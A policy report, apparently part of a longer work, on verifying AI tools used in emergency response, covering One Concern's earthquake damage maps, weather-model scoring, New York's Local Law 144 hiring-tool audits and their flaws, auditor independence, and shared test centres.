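Even a 5% miss rate can matter in a large centre. If software gives wrong advice on 5% of 100,000 calls a year, dispatchers who missed 5% of those 5,000 errors would let 250 through. The result also applies to the team as a whole, not to each dispatcher. If 12 dispatchers each caught five errors out of five, any one of them could still be missing up to 45% of errors.

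Tests on past events are much less conclusive for rare disasters. Suppose a town has had three major floods in 30 years, and the software detects all three when tested on the records. The vendor can truthfully advertise a 100% detection rate, but the software could be missing as many as 63% of such floods. To bring that upper limit below 5%, the town would need records of 59 floods, which would take 590 years to collect at one flood per decade.

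Testing the software on floods from other towns adds less evidence than the number of floods suggests. If one storm floods 20 towns, a single error in the rainfall forecast can spoil the prediction for all of them, so the storm is closer to one test than to 20. Developers can simulate any number of floods, but these mostly test whether the software agrees with the simulator. If the software has correctly predicted all three floods it was tested on, the verifier should therefore write "tested on three floods" in the approval rather than "100%". The town should also keep the gauges, cameras and manual procedures that would reveal a flood the software missed.

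Repeat tests also need more cases than most agencies have. A verifier would need nearly 400 seeded errors before an update, and as many after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the update had lowered the catch rate from 60% to 50%. Examining the recommendations that changed is a more practical way to find problems.

### One Concern's earthquake maps

One Concern, a start-up founded by Stanford graduate students, sold cities software that was supposed to estimate earthquake damage block by block within 15 minutes. New Hampshire Public Radio (2018) reported that the company's exact methods were opaque, but that Dan Ghiorso, a Californian fire chief, already expected the software to be useful. He hoped it would save his crews from driving around 32 square miles to look for damage. The software had not yet been tested in a real earthquake in his district.

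A year later, The New York Times' *This High-Tech Solution to Disaster Response May Be Too Good to Be True* (2019) described what T.J. McDonald of Seattle's emergency management office found when looking closely at a simulated earthquake. The map greyed out a large Costco store because the software relied largely on residential census data and left out many commercial areas. McDonald's own building, made to withstand strong earthquakes, appeared heavily damaged. The software also counted each flat in a tower as a separate building, which inflated the number of destroyed buildings.

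The company revised the product twice, adding the Costco but dropping the entire University of Washington. Each version also gave vastly different damage predictions for the same earthquake, so the city had to redo nearly finished plans for sheltering residents. Company leaders said repeated revision was common in Silicon Valley and helped customers.

The accuracy claims were also unclear. One Concern's chief executive, Ahmad Wani, repeatedly put accuracy at 85%, while a public relations representative said 78%, based on tests on three earthquakes. Both figures measured how often the software put a block in the right damage category. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said the figure was meaningless without knowing how the company had tested the software and whether it beat a simple predictor such as a building's age. The comparison matters because,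 if an earthquake left 78% of blocks undamaged, a map showing no damage anywhere would also be 78% accurate.

The company hadn't published its results in peer-reviewed journals and didn't let outside experts review its methods, for competitive reasons. Its communications director imagined a sceptic asking whether customers just had to trust the company, and answered "Yes". Wani cited human review in the company's defence, saying it never told responders it was replacing their judgement. But San Francisco had planned to use the predictions to decide where to send resources without first sending out engineers.

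This evidence doesn't show how wrong the maps would have been in a real earthquake. Some of the critics were former employees in dispute with the company, and Wani said he had repeatedly asked cities for better building data. But McDonald found these faults, including the missing store, without an earthquake, by looking at places he knew. External validation does roughly the same thing on a larger scale, and he wanted the company to submit to a third-party review.

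Funding arrangements made independent checking harder. When Seattle balked at the cost, One Concern found an insurer to fund the city's use of the software, and the insurer got access to predictions that could influence its prices. Seattle's emergency director said the city would keep using the service, especially as it was free. San Francisco, which had paid $148,000 for its first two years, ended its contract partly because it doubted the predictions. A city that gets the software free may overlook the serious risk to residents if rescuers go to the wrong street.

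### Why weather models are easier to check

Weather forecasts can be checked every day against the weather that followed. The US National Hurricane Center publishes how far each model's forecasts were from the storm's actual track, including when a model was more accurate than the center's own forecasters. Researchers can also compare AI weather models on WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark that Google launched in 2023. Google develops some of the models ranked there, so the benchmark isn't strictly independent, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculation.

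This kind of scoring doesn't require the developer to reveal its code. The scorer needs only the forecast, the time it was made and the observations, which mostly come from weather stations, balloons and satellites that the developer doesn't control. One Concern could have had its damage maps scored in a similar way without revealing its method to competitors. It could have sent each map to a university within 15 minutes of the earthquake, before anyone had surveyed the buildings, and let the university later publish how the map compared with the surveyed damage.

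There would have been far fewer chances to score damage maps after earthquakes than there are to score weather forecasts, and scoring a map would have required surveying every block, including those it showed as undamaged. Public scoring also depends on public observations, which are mostly lacking for urban flash floods.

Weather scores average results from mostly ordinary days, so a model can rank first and still underestimate the worst storm of the decade. The scores also measure only the forecast. Even when a model predicts the rain correctly, the duty officer can wait too long to warn anyone.

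### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's law on hiring software is the most closely studied example of compulsory third-party audits of algorithms. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, allows employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law also covers city agencies, so it could apply to software that screens applicants for firefighting jobs, but it does not cover emergency dispatch software.

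In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers about five months after the law took effect, and the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a conclusion based on other factors. Employers judge this for themselves, and two companies can use the same software when only one needs an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, decided that it doesn't apply, or never used such software.

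Emergency software could produce the same uncertainty. The US federal rules depend on whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision, and each agency also judges this for itself. The EU does slightly better because a developer who claims that a listed emergency tool is exempt must still register it.

The published audits were often poor. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of them from 44 reports. The law's main measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem.

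No ratio can exceed 1 under this definition, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one that did, generally because auditors had chosen a different group for comparison. Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits. Where the number of these applicants was known, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the deliberately extreme assumption that all of them belonged to the group in question. The share fell to 28% under the assumption that they resembled the other applicants.

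Some auditors who lacked real hiring data used artificial data instead, which the law allows. At least one generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The resulting ratios could look excellent, but they were unrelated to how the tool treated anyone. One auditor graded tools as having "passed" various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing grade.

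Enforcement, which relied on complaints, didn't correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city department that enforces the law. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

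Complaints would work even less well for dispatch, because callers seldom know that software is involved. An authority would have to inspect without waiting for a complaint, and would first need a list of the software in use. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State's (2026) coverage of another state audit.

The law had some good effects. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, one of whom said that audits had led clients to document their AI systems and think about using them responsibly. The interviewees mostly liked the law's aims but thought it was a weak way to run audits, and one considered it a poor first attempt.

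The rules on employment, frontier models and cybersecurity that took effect in Illinois and California on 1 January 2026 don't provide for testing emergency software, such as checking whether a vendor's dispatch software recognises a cardiac arrest. The Illinois rules on AI in employment forbid discriminatory use and require notice to workers, but they don't require an audit. California's law on frontier models makes the largest developers describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't oblige them to hire any. California's privacy regulations require some businesses to have regular cybersecurity audits and define what makes an auditor independent, but the auditor can be an employee, and public agencies are exempt.

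### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

In New York the employer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and publishes the result. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the outcome, but Groves and colleagues found that some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent. Many auditors worked for companies they already had a relationship with. Two interviewees thought the fee itself might compromise independence.

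Others argued that some closeness to the client makes for a better audit. One said he could not audit clients properly until he had worked with them on their data. He has a fair point about preparation, but a firm that has organised an agency's data will be reluctant to report that the data are bad. US law already bars auditors of listed companies from selling certain other services to the same client. An emergency agency could hire one firm to help it prepare and another to run the tests.

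The best evidence on how payment affects verifiers comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed, and emissions are easier to measure than a dispatcher's work. Still, a state emergency office could use the same arrangement, with vendors paying into a fund and the office assigning the verifier.

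The assigning office should also publish the reports, including those on systems that failed. The vendor could correct factual mistakes before publication but not block it. In New York, some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues therefore recommend a central public collection that keeps every version of an audit and identifies the software version tested. For emergency systems, the office might have to withhold details that would help an attacker.

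### Trade secrets and private data

Independent auditors can still lack access to the evidence they need. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York's rules don't specify how auditors get access to the algorithm or what evidence they should collect. The law puts duties on the employer, but the vendor usually has the data. Several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues struggled to get it, sometimes because of non-disclosure agreements between vendor and employer. One described having to be aggressive with the vendor.

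An emergency agency has the most leverage over a vendor before it signs the contract, so that is the time to add terms giving the verifier access. A verifier can measure accuracy by submitting cases and recording the software's answers, without seeing the vendor's code. An investigator trying to find out why the software failed may need the code, logs and training data, and could inspect them on the vendor's premises under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor refuses both kinds of access, the agency has to rely on the vendor's own claims about the software.

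The verifier should also choose the cases to test. One New York auditor said that the rules gave so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows of data that produced "stellar results".

Emergency calls contain addresses, illnesses and callers' voices. The verifier can protect callers by running the software inside the agency's own network and taking away only the totals. However, deleting sensitive details altogether can make the test useless. Some New York employers concluded that their tools couldn't be biased because they collected no data on sex or ethnicity, but without that data they couldn't test for bias. Similarly, a dispatch centre that never records a caller's language cannot find out whether its software works worse for people who speak little English.

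### Agreed tests and shared test centres

Vendors and agencies have a lot of freedom because there are no agreed tests. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and an agency could justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024) propose auditing against written criteria and show how to derive them from New York's law. They have carried out such audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also have an interest in the market for audits.

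Criteria for emergency software could borrow from the scale Liu and colleagues used to grade research, which gives up to two points each for external validity, safety measurements, comparison with a baseline, variety of conditions and openness of reporting. A study with no safety measurements can't score above "moderate". A similar rule would stop a dispatch vendor from making up for an unknown miss rate with excellent documentation. A standard also has to specify the data, because New York had an agreed formula and still received audits of random numbers.

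A small county can't afford independent verification alone. A shared test centre could keep a bank of recorded calls, past floods and damage surveys, test each version of a product once, and send the results to every agency that uses it. If a full test cost $200,000 and 50 counties shared it, each would pay $4,000. The EU already helps fund test facilities for AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities, though none of the four is dedicated to emergency management.

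Pooling test cases across the 50 counties also gives the verifier more of them, which it needs to put a useful upper limit on the rate of rare failures. Each county would still need its own short test, because callers, rivers and staff differ. The centre would have to keep some of the pooled cases secret and replace them regularly, since a vendor that obtained them could train its software to pass. If the pool contained few calls from rural areas or in minority languages, all the counties would rely on a test with the same gap.
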